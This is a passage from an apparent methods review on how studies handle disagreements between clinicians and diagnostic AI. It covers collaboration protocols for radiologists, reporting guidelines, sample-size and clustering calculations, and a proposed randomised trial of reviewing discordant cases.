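A panel's majority vote can hide how contested the answer was. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions of fact from those that are partly a matter of taste. If two reviewers differ on whether a note records an instruction to call an ambulance, one has made a mistake and discussion should resolve it. For questions of taste, such as whether a note is complete enough, they want investigators to keep the spread of opinions and report whether the AI falls inside it. Misrai and colleagues would also let auditors answer "insufficient information". Penda's reviewers could have used that option when a clinician ignored advice for a reason not recorded in the notes.

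Audits without AI have the same problem. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, Çetin and Danış (2026) had three emergency physicians use the same ten-item checklist to judge separately whether 117 patients had needed a urinary catheter. They compared the other physicians' ratings with those of a senior physician, but described the senior physician's ratings as a clinical judgment rather than a standard of truth. The Beijing studies would have been easier to interpret if they had treated the senior radiologists' reports the same way.

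### Does the protocol matter more than the clinician?

Kasparov's Law, named after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, is the idea that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) tested it on the diagnosis of spinal fractures from X-rays, with 16 radiologists, a simulated AI and nine protocols for combining their answers. *Validating Kasparov's Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis* (Papale, Lopiano and colleagues) gives further details of what appears to be the same experiment.

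Each radiologist judged 18 X-rays and rated their own confidence. The investigators calculated the decision each protocol would have produced. Under simple majority voting, a third observer breaks a tie. Under the "accuracy-oriented" protocol, three observers judge the case, and if one dissents, the decision goes to the side with the higher average accuracy. The "confidence-oriented" protocol uses average confidence instead. Under other protocols, a second observer judges the X-ray only when the first calls it normal, or only when the first calls it abnormal.

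The best protocols were right in 91% to 92% of cases, compared with 82% for majority voting. Less accurate radiologists gained the most, while the more accurate ones gained little and sometimes got worse. Less accurate radiologists using good protocols also outperformed more accurate ones using poor protocols, which Cabitza takes as support for Kasparov's idea. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021) had reported a similar pattern for 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans.

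The result is weaker than it sounds because the investigators set the simulated AI to be right 89% of the time. The best protocols barely beat the AI alone, and majority voting did worse than it. The accuracy-oriented rule may have done little more than follow the AI. With two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, the rule would always choose the AI's answer, whatever they said. If both disagreed with the AI, its 89% would exceed their average of 75%. If one agreed with it, that pair's average of 82% would exceed the other radiologist's 75%.

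The team classified the protocols as superior or inferior by their results in this same experiment, so it is less surprising that the superior ones did better. Each radiologist read 18 X-rays, so a single answer changes their accuracy by almost six points, and some of the "weak" readers may just have been unlucky. The protocols only recombined answers already on file, so nobody reviewed the disagreements. The study shows that the rule for settling disagreements can matter a great deal, but not that it matters more than skill.

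Combining existing answers with a formula can still be a useful baseline. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that, over more than 2,000 vignettes, pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those of either group alone. A hospital should ask what it gains by paying a third person to discuss two independent opinions if a formula can get most of the benefit from them.

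### What reporting guidelines require

Journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow CONSORT, a checklist of what readers need to know. An extension for trials of AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items. Investigators must state the software's version, how users handled its input, what expertise they needed, and what it produced. They must explain how its output contributed to decisions, including any difference between what users were supposed to do and what they did. They must report any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why there was none. The extension builds on the 2010 checklist, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since replaced.

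None of the 14 items covers how often clinicians and the AI disagreed, who prevailed, and who was right. A separate guideline for small, early studies in live care comes closer, because it covers how far users agreed with the AI and why they departed from its advice. For studies of diagnostic accuracy, the STARD checklist covers whether the people reading a test knew the reference result, and whether the people who set the reference standard knew the test result. Blinding each group to the other's result would have made several of the CT rechecks more convincing.

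Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a longer list for AI that grades other AI, and much of it would suit a discrepancy review. It includes the full table of right and wrong answers, separate results for cases on which clinicians agreed and cases on which they split, and a review of randomly chosen agreements. The most useful addition would be counts of the disagreements in which the AI was right and those in which the clinician was right, each split by whose answer became final. From those four numbers, a reader could tell whether the review step tended to pick the correct answer or simply favored one side.

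### How many patients a trial needs

Penda's 2026 trial recorded treatment failure in about 2% of patients. Suppose a better tool could reduce that to 1.5%, preventing one failure in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many patients in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.015, the bracket is 0.0344 and the denominator is 0.000025, so n is about 10,800 per arm. Penda's trial had fewer than 4,700 per arm. By the same formula, it could reliably have detected only a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.3% or lower, a reduction of more than a third.

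That calculation treats patients as independent, but Penda randomised clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike those patients' results are. At Penda, m was about 90. With an illustrative ρ of 0.01, the multiplier would be 1.9 and each arm would need about 20,500 patients and 225 clinicians.

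Penda had only about 50 clinicians per arm, and recruiting more patients for each clinician would not have been enough. As the number of patients per clinician grows, the information from k clinicians approaches that from k/ρ independent patients, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients who see the same clinician. For 50 clinicians and a ρ of 0.01, the limit is 5,000 patients, less than half of what the trial would need. The network would have had to find more clinicians or randomise individual visits. If it randomised visits, clinicians would carry what they learned from the tool into visits without it.

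The formula also helps explain why so many studies rate notes instead of following patients. Detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%, as in Penda's 2025 study, takes only about 600 patients per arm before allowing for clustering. Researchers can manage a study of that size, but they then have to argue that better ratings mean healthier patients.

### A trial of the review step

None of the seven cases randomised the review itself. MASAI randomised an entire way of reading, Penda randomised access to a tool, and the vignette trial randomised the order of opinions. To isolate the review, a trial could randomise cases after the disagreement has arisen:

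1. The clinician assesses the patient and commits to an answer. The AI assesses the same patient separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. Software compares the two answers, using a definition of disagreement fixed in advance.
3. A computer assigns each discordant case to one of three groups. In the first, the clinician's answer stands. In the second, a reviewer looks at the case again without seeing the AI's answer. In the third, the reviewer sees it.
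4. Some concordant cases join the reviewers' list at random. Without them, a reviewer in the second group would know that the AI disagreed just because the case had arrived.
5. People who know neither the group nor the AI's answer record what happened to each patient over a fixed period.

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of another look, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the AI's opinion. Investigators can use the concordant cases to estimate shared errors. They can also use the two recorded first answers to calculate how accurate a simple formula would have been without a reviewer.

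Randomising only discordant cases makes the trial more efficient, because reviewing disagreements cannot help patients on whom the clinician and the AI agree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of patients, and review reduces bad outcomes in that group from 8% to 3%. Across all patients, that is a fall of half a percentage point, such as from 2.0% to 1.5%. A simple comparison of review with no review would need about 320 discordant cases per group, which would mean assessing about 6,500 patients, compared with 21,600 for a conventional trial. Separating the two effects would require more patients. If each accounted for half of the benefit, every group would need about 1,600 discordant cases, and hospitals would have to assess about 47,000 patients to find them, which is feasible for a national screening programme but not for a single hospital.

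The trial would raise an ethical problem by leaving some known disagreements unreviewed, although many hospitals already don't recheck reports that AI disputes. Suspected brain bleeds and lung clots would still be too urgent to assign at random, so the investigators would have to send them straight to a reviewer and exclude them from the comparison. The trial would then measure the benefit of review for less urgent findings, such as a lung nodule or a faint mark on a mammogram.
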